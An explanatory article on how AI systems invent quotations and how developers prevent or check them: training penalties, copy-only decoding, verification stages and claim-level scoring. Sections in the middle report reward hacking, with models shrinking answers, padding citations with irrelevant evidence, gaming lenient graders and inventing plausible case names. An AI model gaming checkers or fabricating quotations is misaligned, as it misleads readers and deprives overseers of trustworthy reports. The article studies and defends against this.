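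Despite its name, Quote-Tuning does little to prevent false quotations. It rewards copied wording whether or not the words are in quotation marks, and never checks who said them. It also counts many short matches as much as a few long ones, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The chatbot's invented Whitlock quotation begins "Public safety has to come", which at 25 characters is long enough to count as a match. If that phrase appears anywhere in Wikipedia, the invented quotation gets some credit. The method also draws only on what a model has memorized, so it can't supply the real words of an obscure official.

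A later paper, *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026), describes preference training with an added term that pushes the model towards the correct quotation from a named segment of a named document. But its success measure accepts either an exact match or a passage that a similarity score rates as equivalent, so an altered quotation can pass.

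### What an invented quotation should cost

Neither GopherCite nor Quote-Tuning attaches an explicit penalty to an invented quotation. Take the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, with 1 point for a real quotation, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an invented one. If p is the chance that a quotation is real, abstaining is better once the penalty exceeds

λ = p ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance that the quotation is real | Average reward if λ = 1 | Average reward if λ = 9 | Penalty above which abstaining is better |
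|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.90 | −8.50 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −4.00 | 1 |
| 90% | +0.80 | 0.00 | 9 |
| 99% | +0.98 | +0.90 | 99 |

A model quoting a county official from memory might be right one time in 20, so even a tiny penalty would make abstaining the better choice. A model with the minutes in front of it might copy correctly 99 times in 100, so a penalty of 9 would still leave quoting worthwhile. The same penalty can therefore discourage guessing from memory without discouraging quoting from documents.

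Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this rule in *Honesty Is a Race* on a small model that answered grade-school math problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at about 2.3. It still answered most problems under a penalty of about 2.9, but almost always replied "I don't know" under a penalty of about 9. The real threshold was probably somewhat higher than predicted because the model became more accurate during training, which raises the break-even penalty.

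A heavy penalty at the start could therefore teach a model to refuse every request for a quotation before it has learned to copy one. Bottman and Oblomkov found that the order of training mattered in logic puzzles where the model could give an answer with a checkable proof or bluff. Its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% when the reward for valid proofs was low from the start. It stayed at least 67% honest under the same low reward if an earlier phase had rewarded only valid proofs. By analogy, a developer could first train a model to copy from documents and raise the penalty for inventions later.

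The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every real quotation but also 30% of invented ones, perhaps because it checks only the gist. If 5% of a model's quotations are real, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5% of them would pass. The break-even penalty then rises from 0.05 to about 0.50 (0.335 ÷ 0.665). Training also favours the kinds of invention that pass most often, so the 30% is likely to grow.

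### Short, true and irrelevant

Requiring an exact match closes that loophole, but a model can still earn the full reward with an irrelevant quotation. If the minutes of Whitlock's meeting begin with "Good evening, everyone", the model could answer a question about the bridge by quoting those words.

Training does produce this kind of behaviour. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for answers that its sources supported. The reward rose to 98.9%, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of copied text nearly doubled. Exact match, which measures whether an answer contains the expected facts, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. This happened partly because the reward applied to whole answers, so empty or copied sentences were rewarded when they appeared in a high-scoring answer. Common defences stopped one shortcut but led the model to another.

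Answers can also be long, true and irrelevant. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a program that checks each claim against web search results. In an early experiment, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers compared several rewards:

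| Reward | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

When rewarded for accuracy and detail, the model produced the most accurate claims and the least useful answers. The relevance reward fixed most of the usefulness problem. A language model compared each new answer with the original model's answer to the same question, and the new answer got a bonus if it was better. This reduced accuracy by a few points.

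Other checkers have encouraged padding. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that had to explain why a security system had blocked an action. The checker tested only whether the cited evidence was sufficient. The model cited eight facts, five of them irrelevant, and got full marks. A model given an exact reward, which also took account of irrelevant evidence, cited only the four facts that mattered. In the legal experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), training rewarded the model for producing citations, and the number per answer rose about tenfold. All 12 case names that the researchers extracted after training passed a check of their form. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

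### Rewards that are harder to game

A better checker reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI graders, one that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. The trained model's quality peaked partway through training under the weaker grader but kept rising under the stronger one. Even then, the panel rejected 15–28% of the points the stronger grader newly awarded during training.

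Developers have also started to reward several things separately. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives one reward for a correct answer, another for a citation that supports it, and a third for refusing when the documents contain no answer. A model that quoted a pleasantry from the minutes would earn neither of the first two. Like a magazine checker, *DR Tulu* (2025) tests separately whether a citation leads to a real retrieved passage and whether that passage supports the claim. The weights matter, however, because *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward to content and 40% to structure, so perfectly formed citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4 out of 1.

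A model may also attach a relevant quotation to an answer it would have given anyway. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) discourages this by altering the evidence during training and testing whether the answer changes. If someone changed "north pier" to "south pier" in Whitlock's minutes, a model that was using them should change its answer too.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a stricter reward for finding sources. A small model reads a passage with its citation removed, searches for the missing paper, and earns a reward only if it picks the one the original author cited, so a real but irrelevant paper earns nothing. The drawback is that the model also earns nothing if it picks another paper that supports the passage equally well. A similar exercise could remove a quotation from a news article and have the model find it in the transcript.

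Rewards for sourcing don't always make answers worse. In *MCite-RL* (2026), a model that answered questions from visual documents did better with citation rewards than without them, including on kinds of data it had not trained on. This result may differ from the failures above because of what else the reward measured, but the experiments also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them.

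A developer who has trained a model against one checker should test it with another, because the model may have learned to make errors that the first one misses. Similarly, Stephen Glass got past The New Republic's checkers partly because he had done their job. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of their fact-checking program and a small AI judge for training, then the original program and a stronger judge for the final test.

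## Copy-only quotation: preventing invented wording as the text is generated

Training can make invented quotations rarer, but a trained model still writes each quotation one token at a time, and any token may be wrong. Developers can instead impose a copy-only rule, which allows text in quotation marks only if software copied it from a stored source. The model still chooses what to quote, but a program supplies or controls the words.

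OCCRP has a similar limit for reporters, who usually can't quote an interview verbatim if they have only notes. Under either rule, the writer has to paraphrase if nobody stored the speaker's exact words. OCCRP relies on people to copy from the transcript correctly and on a checker to catch their mistakes, whereas the copy-only rule leaves the copying to software.

Language models often miscopy text they have been given. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three small open models reproduce passages from their input, which included contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. On average, only 51.9% of the outputs were exact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, reached 56.0% on the contracts. Some outputs contained a wrong character, while others stopped too early or ran on too long. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) report in *Strategies for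 Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models also tend to correct typos, capitalization and even factual mistakes as they copy.

### Pointing to a passage

In the first kind of copy-only system, the model gives a location and never has to reproduce the words:

1. Software divides each document into pieces, usually sentences or paragraphs, and numbers them.
2. It puts the numbered pieces into the model's input along with the user's question.
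3. Where a quotation belongs in the answer, the model outputs a document number and a start and end position.
4. A program looks up that location, copies the stored text and puts it in quotation marks.

If the model cites document 9 when there are only three documents, the program finds nothing to copy and rejects the quotation. But it copies any real sentence the model cites word for word, even if the sentence is irrelevant.

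The positions need to be visible in the input, because models process text as tokens and are bad at counting characters. Semin and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B mark the names in a text by giving their character positions. Its score rose from 27.7 to 70.0 out of 100 when the researchers wrote each word's position in front of it.

mattyyeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a version developed at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. Each paragraph-sized piece of a document has a unique reference. In the simplest version, the model writes out both the reference and the quotation, and the program throws away the model's wording. It then looks up the reference and displays the stored text in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

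In a test of 60 cases, none of the boxes contained invented text. The share of answers with a relevant quotation was 92%, compared with 90% for an ordinary retrieval system, and hallucinations outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. The two-point difference in relevance is about one answer, so the test suggests that the method did no obvious harm but can't show that it improved the choice of quotations.

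*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that first selects relevant sentences from the source notes. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and the software inserts the selected sentences into it verbatim.

Anthropic sells a feature of this kind to developers who build on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model outputs its citations in a standard format. A program then converts each citation into a document number, a location and the cited text. In the documentation's example, the source is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A citation for the colour of the grass runs from character 0 to 20 and includes the whole first sentence.

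The cited sentence comes from the document, but Claude writes the answer around it. If Claude uses quotation marks in its own prose, the citation feature doesn't make the quoted words match a source. A developer who wants copy-only quotation has to display the cited text and remove any other quotation marks around words attributed to a real person. They also have to check that a citation is there, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee one for every value a user asks for.

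According to a code example from Anthropic, the feature also won't return a citation to a document or location outside the supplied sources. In the launch announcement, Anthropic quotes a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two problems and comes from a testimonial, so it doesn't show how many invented quotations the feature prevented.

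### Restricting the next word

In the second kind of system, the model still generates the quotation, but software limits its choice of tokens. The model can use any token in its own prose, but once it opens a quotation, the software sets the probability of every token that doesn't continue a passage in the source to zero. Menick and colleagues used this method in GopherCite, which also had to give the exact title of a supplied document before it could begin a quotation.

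Suppose the source is this invented transcript of Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner:

1. "We closed it on Tuesday because inspectors found a crack in the north pier."
2. "We closed the car park on Wednesday."
3. "The bridge is safe for people on foot, but nobody should drive a lorry over it."

For simplicity, each word in this example is one token, and quotations can start only at the beginning of a sentence. After the opening quotation mark, the model can choose only "We" or "The". After "We closed", it can choose only "it" or "the". The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining words to add up to 100%. The first row below shows this step. In the second row, a user has asked when the bridge will reopen, which the transcript doesn't mention.

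| Quotation so far | Probabilities before the restriction | Allowed | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| We closed | it 45%, Mill 30%, the 15%, others 10% | it, the | it 75%, the 25% |
| We | will 90%, closed 1%, others 9% | closed | closed 100% |

In the second case, the model was about to invent a promise about reopening. The restriction prevents that but makes the model copy a real sentence that doesn't answer the question. The software therefore needs to be able to abandon a quotation. It could add up the probabilities of the allowed words before rescaling them and, if the total is very low, go back and remove the opening quotation mark. The total is 60% in the first row and 1% in the second.

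Zhang, Gao and colleagues found a related warning sign in one of the models they tested, Qwen3-8B. When it copied correctly, it usually scored the source's next token far above the best alternative. Errors clustered where the two scores were nearly tied. The researchers' system, CopyGen, uses a small trained component to adjust the scores at those points. CopyGen proposes a stretch of source text, tests it token by token and keeps only the part that passes.

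Tokens complicate the restriction because they don't always line up with words or punctuation. A model may read "Hello" as one token but write it as "Hel" followed by "lo". If the software allowed only the token it found in the input, it would wrongly block "Hel". A closing quotation mark may also share a token with the comma after it. Semin and colleagues handle these cases by allowing any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text, including tokens that also close the quotation.

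### Searching millions of pages for the next word

A program can search a short transcript again at every step, but a large archive needs an index. The index works like an alphabetical list with one row for each position in the archive, containing all the text from that position onwards. All the rows that begin with "We closed" sit together, and the allowed words are those that come next in these rows. Each new word narrows the block of rows.

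An FM-index is a compressed form of this list. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) uses one because an ordinary search index can't efficiently look up phrases of any length. A tree of possible continuations would have to store the rest of the document separately for every starting point. An FM-index is usually much smaller than the original text, and *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) points out that the time needed to find the allowed tokens doesn't grow with the size of the archive. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a version for internet-scale collections that leaves the index on disk, so a machine with little memory can search them.

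But the restriction weakens as the archive grows. Only two words can follow "We closed" in Whitlock's transcript, but across millions of pages hundreds could, nearly all of them from other people's sentences. *1-PAGER* (2023) shows one way to narrow the choice. Once its model has generated the search phrase "Ten Commandments", the next phrase has to come from a document that contains the first. A quotation system could also have the model choose Whitlock's transcript first, then allow only wording from that transcript.

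### The cost in speed and quality

The restriction adds almost no time. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, had six open models copy texts and put tags around selected passages, while software blocked any token that would change the text. The models generated 19.5 tokens a second with the restriction and 19.4 without it. Of 255,312 restricted outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the text, all because the model didn't finish its answer. The same prompts without the restriction produced wrong text 34.6% of the time on the configurations that the researchers ran for every method.

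However, copying the whole document to mark one passage wastes tokens. On long legal texts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, this method generated 3.6 times as many tokens as asking for a list of passages. Asking for a list was also more accurate on four of the six datasets, because the models chose better passages.

CopyGen is faster than ordinary generation because it can accept many source tokens at once. It raised the average share of exact outputs from 51.9% to 70.3% and the speed from 59 to 901 tokens a second. Simply blocking tokens that weren't in the source left the share of exact outputs at 51.6%, because the models could still start or stop copying in the wrong place. On the contracts, where the output also had to follow a data format, blocking produced no exact outputs. An exact quotation of the wrong length also counts as a failure, so CopyGen's remaining failures aren't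 necessarily invented wording.

Restricted decoding can also cause many refusals. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared it with simply asking two open models to quote. If a restricted answer failed, the software retried up to three times, then declined to answer. Refusals rose from 0.2% to 56.6% on a set of ambiguous factual questions, but reached only 5.0% on biomedical questions. The researchers suspect many documents for the ambiguous questions contained no explicit evidence, in which case declining was often right.

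Some failures were trivial, such as one model writing "responsive" where the source had "responsible". Restricted decoding would have rejected the attempt and started over. The researchers instead let the model finish, then replaced its quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. This reduced refusals on the ambiguous questions to 41.7%.

A developer also needs access to a model's token probabilities to restrict decoding in this way, but many commercial models are available only through a service that returns finished text. With those models, a developer can still have the model give a reference and have a separate program insert the quoted words.

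### Quoting from memory

A model without a stored source has only its weights, and a program can't look up and copy a passage from them. In Cooper and colleagues' example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 35.8% chance of producing either Fitzgerald's exact text or one of two versions within a few tokens of it. When it produces one of the three, the wording is wrong about 60% of the time.

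In the researchers' Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of passages passed the one-in-a-thousand threshold for exact wording, and 2.57% passed when they allowed a few changed tokens. In some of their tests, a passage had no chance of coming out exactly but more than an 85% chance of coming out nearly right. Asking the model again would only have produced more altered versions.

Even when a model's quotation is partly wrong, software can search an archive for fragments of it, find the original and copy the words from there. Restricted decoding can enforce the original wording while the model writes. For example, if the model is quoting *The Great Gatsby* from the archive and is about to write a wrong word, the software blocks that word and allows only Fitzgerald's. If the archive doesn't contain the source, the software should remove the quotation marks or have the model abstain.

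### What copying cannot prevent

A program can copy every word correctly and still give readers a false or misleading quotation.

- The model may credit Whitlock's sentence to the mayor. Software can reduce this risk by storing the speaker's name with each sentence and inserting both together. News articles need extra care, because most of their words are the reporter's. A program that copied "stupid trade war" from an article about Justin Trudeau could put a journalist's phrase in his mouth.
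- The model may cut a quotation short. If quotations can end anywhere, "The bridge is safe" passes. Copying whole sentences keeps Whitlock's warning about lorries, but it wouldn't help if she had given the warning in her next sentence. Whether a copied quotation supports its claim needs a separate check.
- The source may be false. Before Ars Technica took down its article about Scott Shambaugh, software could have copied the invented quotations from it perfectly.
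- The transcript may be wrong. If a transcriber heard "south pier" instead of "north pier", the program will copy "south". Only somebody who goes back to the recording can find the error.
- The words may be a translator's. The program can quote the original instead, or label the translation.
- The model may invent a statement without using quotation marks. "Whitlock said the bridge would stay closed until every inspection was complete" never triggers the restriction. A strict rule on quotation marks could even make such sentences more common, because a model that can't quote may paraphrase something nobody said.

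Štulc and Drchal warn that users may mistake a guarantee about wording for a guarantee of correctness. Linking each quotation to its place in the source would help, because readers could see who was speaking and what came next.

### Fiction and hypothetical speech

A copy-only rule that covered every quotation mark would block the many uses that don't report what somebody said. A novelist needs dialogue that no source contains. A tenant may ask a chatbot what to tell a landlord, and the most useful answer may be a sentence in quotation marks. People also put quotation marks around titles, words under discussion and phrases they are mocking.

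The rule could instead cover only words presented as something a real person or organization actually said or wrote. Software would then have to tell reporting from fiction, which is sometimes hard. For example, a user might ask for a comic scene in which a real senator argues with a parking attendant. The model can reasonably write it if the text makes clear that it's a joke, but a reader who sees only one line may mistake it for a real quotation.

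mattyyeung's blue boxes avoid some of this difficulty by reserving a special display for copied text, which leaves the model free to use ordinary quotation marks elsewhere. According to mattyyeung, users understood the difference intuitively. But the colour may disappear when somebody pastes the answer into an email or a draft. A journalist collecting quotations, as Benj Edwards was, could end up with copied and invented sentences that look exactly alike. For real people's words, a safer system would therefore also remove ordinary quotation marks from anything it hadn't copied.

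## Verbatim quotes in clinical answers: checking quotations after the text is written

Many people who use language models, such as journalists in a newsroom with a commercial chatbot, can't control how the model writes and can only check its quotations afterwards. A program can easily search a source for the quoted words, but determining whether those words establish the claim beside them is much harder.

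In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University had 14 models answer 222 medical questions and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They measured separately whether each quotation matched the source text and whether it supported the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

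### What a medical test can show about quoting people

The models had to find the relevant passage, copy it exactly and use it to support a statement, as a reporter does with a transcript. The passages came from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, so the researchers could check each quotation against a fixed text.

People are harder to quote than guidelines. A model can confuse one speaker with another, but a guideline has no individual speaker. Nobody had to transcribe the study's four guidelines from a recording, and they contain no jokes or replies to hostile questions. In the study, quotations serve as evidence for the model's own sentences, like footnotes, whereas in a news article the quoted words may themselves be the news. If an article reports only that Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, said "We closed it on Tuesday",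 then checking that the words match the source and that she said them establishes most of what the reader needs. Checking whether the quotation supports the article's claim matters more when the article draws a conclusion from her words, for instance that she blames the inspectors.

The conditions were also favourable. A model had written each question from a particular part of a guideline, so an answer always existed. Another model chose about four sections per question, which included the right one about 92% of the time. All 14 models received the same sections. The study can't show how often a model would invent an answer when no record contains one, which may be the case for a question about what a county official said.

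### Four stages and their rates

The instructions asked for two or three short sentences, with a citation after each claim. A citation consisted of a section's identifier and a short quotation from it. The researchers then checked the answers in four stages:

1. A program removed the citations, noted where they had been, and split the remaining text into sentences. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
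2. The program checked whether each claim had a citation. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it, so five citations at the end of an answer covered one sentence.
3. The program searched the cited section for the quoted words.
4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the question, the claim and its matching quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradicted it.

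These stages produce several rates with different denominators. The last one in the table includes a later search for missing evidence.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | Claims with a citation | All claims | 98.0% | 74.8% |
| Verbatim compliance | Citations whose quotation matches | All citations | 100.0% | 69.0% |
| Strict claim support | Claims that matching quotations fully support | Claims with a matching quotation | 37.8% | 44.1% |
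| Certified claims | Claims that matching quotations fully support | All claims | 37.1% | 24.9% |
| Supported claims | Certified claims, plus those rescued by the later search | All claims | 85.1% | 38.6% |

Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, beats Opus 5 on strict claim support because that rate excludes every claim for which Haiku had no matching quotation. Its other rates also rest on fewer claims than its 792 sentences might suggest. Only 345 of them counted as claims, partly because Haiku often worked the guideline's text into its own sentences, which left too little text to count as a claim once the program had removed the citations.

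OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the highest share of certified claims, at 78.3%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%, and the older GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest share, at 13.2%. Eleven of the 14 models had a matching quotation for more than 90% of their claims.

In the clinical test, 93.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's quotations were exact, whereas in *When Copying Is Hard* the same model reproduced only 56.0% of contract passages exactly. One likely reason is that the contract test required a particular passage in full, while the clinical test let the model choose a short passage and stop anywhere.

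### Why matching quotations fell short

Opus 5 rarely quoted something irrelevant. Of its 645 claims with a matching quotation, 244 had full support, 399 had partial support and two had none. In 347 of the 401 claims without full support, the claim added something the quotation didn't mention. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. In another 40 cases, the claim was stronger than the guideline, for example turning "reasonable" into "should". If software had inserted the stored text, every quotation would have matched, but these claims would still have lacked full support.

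Sentence length explains only part of the gap in strict claim support between Opus 5 (37.8%) and GPT-5.4 (76.9%). Long sentences contain more points to support, and about half of Opus 5's claims ran to 35 words or more, but GPT-5.4 did better at every length. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long sentences and kept its own success rate for each, its score would have risen only to about 45%.

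The instructions explain more of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues first asked for a "SHORT" quotation. When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, quotations became about 27% longer, and the share of certified claims rose to 54.0% for Opus 5, 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Results also varied between runs. Opus 5 scored about 43% in each of two repeat runs under the original instructions, so the 37.1% was its lowest score of the three.

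The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each claim that went beyond its quotation, along with all the sections the original model had read, and asked it to copy out passages supporting the whole claim. The program accepted only passages that matched the source. For Opus 5, this produced evidence for 316 of 345 such claims. Together with the 244 claims that already had full support, that brought the total supported to 560 of 658, or 85.1%.

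Opus 5 had therefore probably taken most of its extra details from the guidelines, even though its quotations left them out. The 85.1% is less certain than the earlier rates because the program rechecked only the wording of the new passages, and the same model that found them judged whether they were sufficient.

When a quotation comes from a person, searching only for supporting remarks could do harm. If an article says that Whitlock opposes reopening the bridge, a model could probably find a cautious remark of hers to justify the claim and overlook three enthusiastic ones. A checker should also search for remarks that contradict the claim.

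### Checking the model that judges support

Two of the researchers tested the judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. The judge had rated 30 of the pairs fully supported, 30 partially supported, and 10 unsupported or contradicted. One researcher agreed with it on 64 pairs (91.4%) and the other on 62 (88.6%). They agreed with each other on 64.

Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the first researcher, chance alone would produce about 39.6% agreement, so

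kappa = (0.914 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.396) = 0.858

The second researcher's kappa was 0.810. In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the researcher. Both researchers accepted all 30 verdicts of full support, but they thought four or five of the 30 claims judged partially supported deserved full support too. If the same proportion held for Opus 5's 399 partial verdicts, its share of certified claims would be about 45% to 47%, which still leaves a large gap between matching and support. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and independent clinicians might have judged the pairs differently.

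Changing the judge changed the percentages, but GPT-5.4 had higher strict claim support than Opus 5 with both judges. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 76.3% and Opus 5 scored 38.9%. With xAI's Grok 4.3, they scored 64.1% and 29.6%.

Other judge models are too lenient. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), vets and veterinary students decided whether excerpts from research articles supported claims about animal medicine. These experts rejected almost half the claims, while four of the 12 judge models rejected only around 20%. Before publication, a lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one, because an editor can overrule an unnecessary warning but never sees an error that the judge has passed.

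### How exact a match has to be

The program in the clinical study accepted three kinds of match. An exact match copies the source character for character. A normalized match may differ in capitalization, spacing, the style of dashes and quotation marks, and formatting such as the guideline's own reference numbers. An elided match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it must appear in the cited section in their original order. The program ignored pieces shorter than ten characters and required at least two pieces of ten or more characters.

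Small changes to such rules can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the veterinary study, only 41.5% of the excerpts from Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, matched the cited lines exactly. Allowing ellipses and searching the whole article raised the figure to 59.5%, ignoring formatting raised it to 62.2%, and counting faithful paraphrases as well raised it to 85.5%. A developer could report the same excerpts as 42% or 86% accurate. A check on quotations of people has to reject paraphrases, because they alter the quoted words.

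Ellipses matter more in some systems than in others. GPT-5.4 had no elided matches in the clinical study, but allowing ellipses in the veterinary study raised its match rate from 80.2% to 94.5%.

Writers also use square brackets to show that they have changed a word. Under the instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test on legal documents, checkers leave a word such as "[W]here" out of the search, but the rest of the quotation must appear verbatim in the court's opinion. This allows a quotation to pass when the writer has only changed a capital letter, but someone still has to read any longer text in brackets.

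Suppose the minutes of a county meeting record Whitlock as saying, "The bridge will not reopen to lorries this year. The county’s inspectors found a crack in the north pier." The table applies the clinical study's rules to six ways of quoting her.

| Printed quotation | Claim beside it | Match | Support, judged from the quotation alone | What catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The county’s inspectors found a crack in the north pier." | Inspectors found a crack | Exact | Full | No error |
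| "the county's inspectors found a crack in the north pier" | Inspectors found a crack | Normalized | Full | No error |
| "The county’s inspectors found a crack in the south pier." | The south pier has a crack | None | Not tested | The match test |
| "The county’s inspectors found a crack in the north pier." | Inspectors found a crack on Monday | Exact | Partial | The support test |
| "The bridge will … reopen to lorries this year." | Lorries can return this year | Elided | Full | Reading the deleted word |
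| "reopen to lorries this year" | Lorries can return this year | Exact | Probably full | Reading the whole sentence |

The second quotation differs from the minutes only in its small "t" and straight apostrophe. The third has nine of its ten words right but gives the wrong pier, and a program that accepted 90% similarity would pass it.

The ellipsis in the fifth quotation removes only "not", but the quotation still passes both tests. The judge in the clinical study received the quotation without the text around it, so it couldn't have detected the missing word. This weakness hardly affects the study's results, because matches with ellipses made up at most 7.3% of any model's citations. Banning ellipses wouldn't solve the problem, since the sixth quotation reverses Whitlock's meaning by copying five consecutive words exactly.

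Broadcasters can do the same with video. DW reports that the BBC programme *Panorama* joined two excerpts from a 2021 speech by Donald Trump, spoken over 50 minutes apart, making him appear to incite the Capitol riot. If the excerpts were in their original order, a transcript with an ellipsis between them would pass the elided test. The BBC apologized but denied that Trump had grounds for a defamation suit. Turley's *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed his suit to proceed in November 2026. Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle* (2026) reports that in December the BBC told the court that the edit's implications were "true or substantially true". As in *Masson*, the dispute is about meaning, and searching for the quoted words cannot settle it.

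Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, trained a model to detect headlines that quote people out of context. The model searches the article for a quotation with the same meaning as the one in the headline. A similar method could compare a shortened quotation with the full passage in a transcript.

### A procedure for quotations of people

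Checking quotations from people requires the stages used in the clinical study, plus verification of the speaker, the date and the surrounding context. Programs can do much of the searching, but several steps need a second model or a person.

1. A program lists every passage in quotation marks with its speaker, date, source and the claim beside it. A second model sets aside titles, fiction and hypothetical speech. The writer has to supply any missing speaker, and models often omit one. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the background to quotations without asking who wrote them, it named nobody for 47% of those by white men and 64% of those by Black women.
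2. The program fetches the source, preferably a transcript or original document rather than another outlet's report. If it finds none, it marks the quotation as unverified, and a person looks for a recording or phones the speaker.
3. The program looks for an exact match, then a normalized one, and accepts no changed words outside square brackets. When a match fails, a second model can sort the failure into a formatting difference, a paraphrase or an invention. Kartáč and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this, and it agreed with their own labels on 89 of 100 excerpts. The writer then copies the real words, removes the quotation marks or cuts the passage.
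4. If the source is a translation, a person who knows both languages compares it with the original. Reuters' *Standards & Values* warns reporters about translating a quotation back into the language it came from, because the result is almost certain to differ from what the speaker said.
5. The program compares the speaker's name with the label in the transcript. In an article without labels, a second model works out who "she" is, and a person settles doubtful cases.
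6. The program reads the date of the source, and a second model looks for the date of the remark, which may be much earlier. A person decides whether an old remark is still fair to use. If Whitlock called the bridge safe a month before inspectors found the crack, the article has to give the date.
7. The program retrieves the sentences around the quotation, the question the speaker was answering and any deleted words. A second model compares the meaning with and without them. A person reads every quotation it flags and every one that contains an ellipsis. Reuters allows reporters to delete only redundant words, and only if the sense stays the same. It also tells them to describe a smile or a wink that affects the meaning, which a checker can find only in a video or by asking somebody who was there.
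8. A second model, given the context as well as the quotation, tests every point of the claim for support. The checking instructions in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) make a useful distinction here: a page on the right subject may still not support the specific claim. A person decides the disputed cases.
9. After the last edit, the program repeats the match on the final text and sends any changed quotation or claim back through the other steps.

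The second model saves a lot of reading, but how much depends on its accuracy. Suppose a newsroom has 1,000 quotations that match their sources, and 50 of them mislead readers because of missing context. If the model flags 90% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a person has to read 45 + 95 = 140 quotations instead of 1,000, and the model misses five misleading ones. If it flags only half of the misleading ones, it misses 25. A newsroom can estimate these rates by testing the model on quotations its own checkers have already judged.

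*VetScore* rates each claim from 1 to 5 by the harm it could do if it were wrong. An unsupported drug dose, rated 5, counts about 50 times as much as unsupported filler, rated 1. A newsroom could similarly have a person read every quotation that contains an accusation, even if the model doesn't flag it, and check only a sample of the pleasantries.

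## Biographies and PersonQA: checking claims about people that carry no quotation marks

A copy-only rule doesn't cover sentences without quotation marks, so a chatbot can still paraphrase something nobody said or accuse somebody of an invented crime. For example, it could falsely write that Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, pleaded guilty in 2019 to taking bribes from a paving contractor, and she could lose her job. The embezzlement claim that led Mark Walters to sue OpenAI also came in a summary rather than a quotation.

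Catching such sentences requires checking every factual claim about a person, as a New Yorker checker does with a pencil and a printed proof. Researchers have automated part of that work.

### Splitting a biography into facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known method. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. Other annotators then looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia. A biography's score is

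score = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the biography

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

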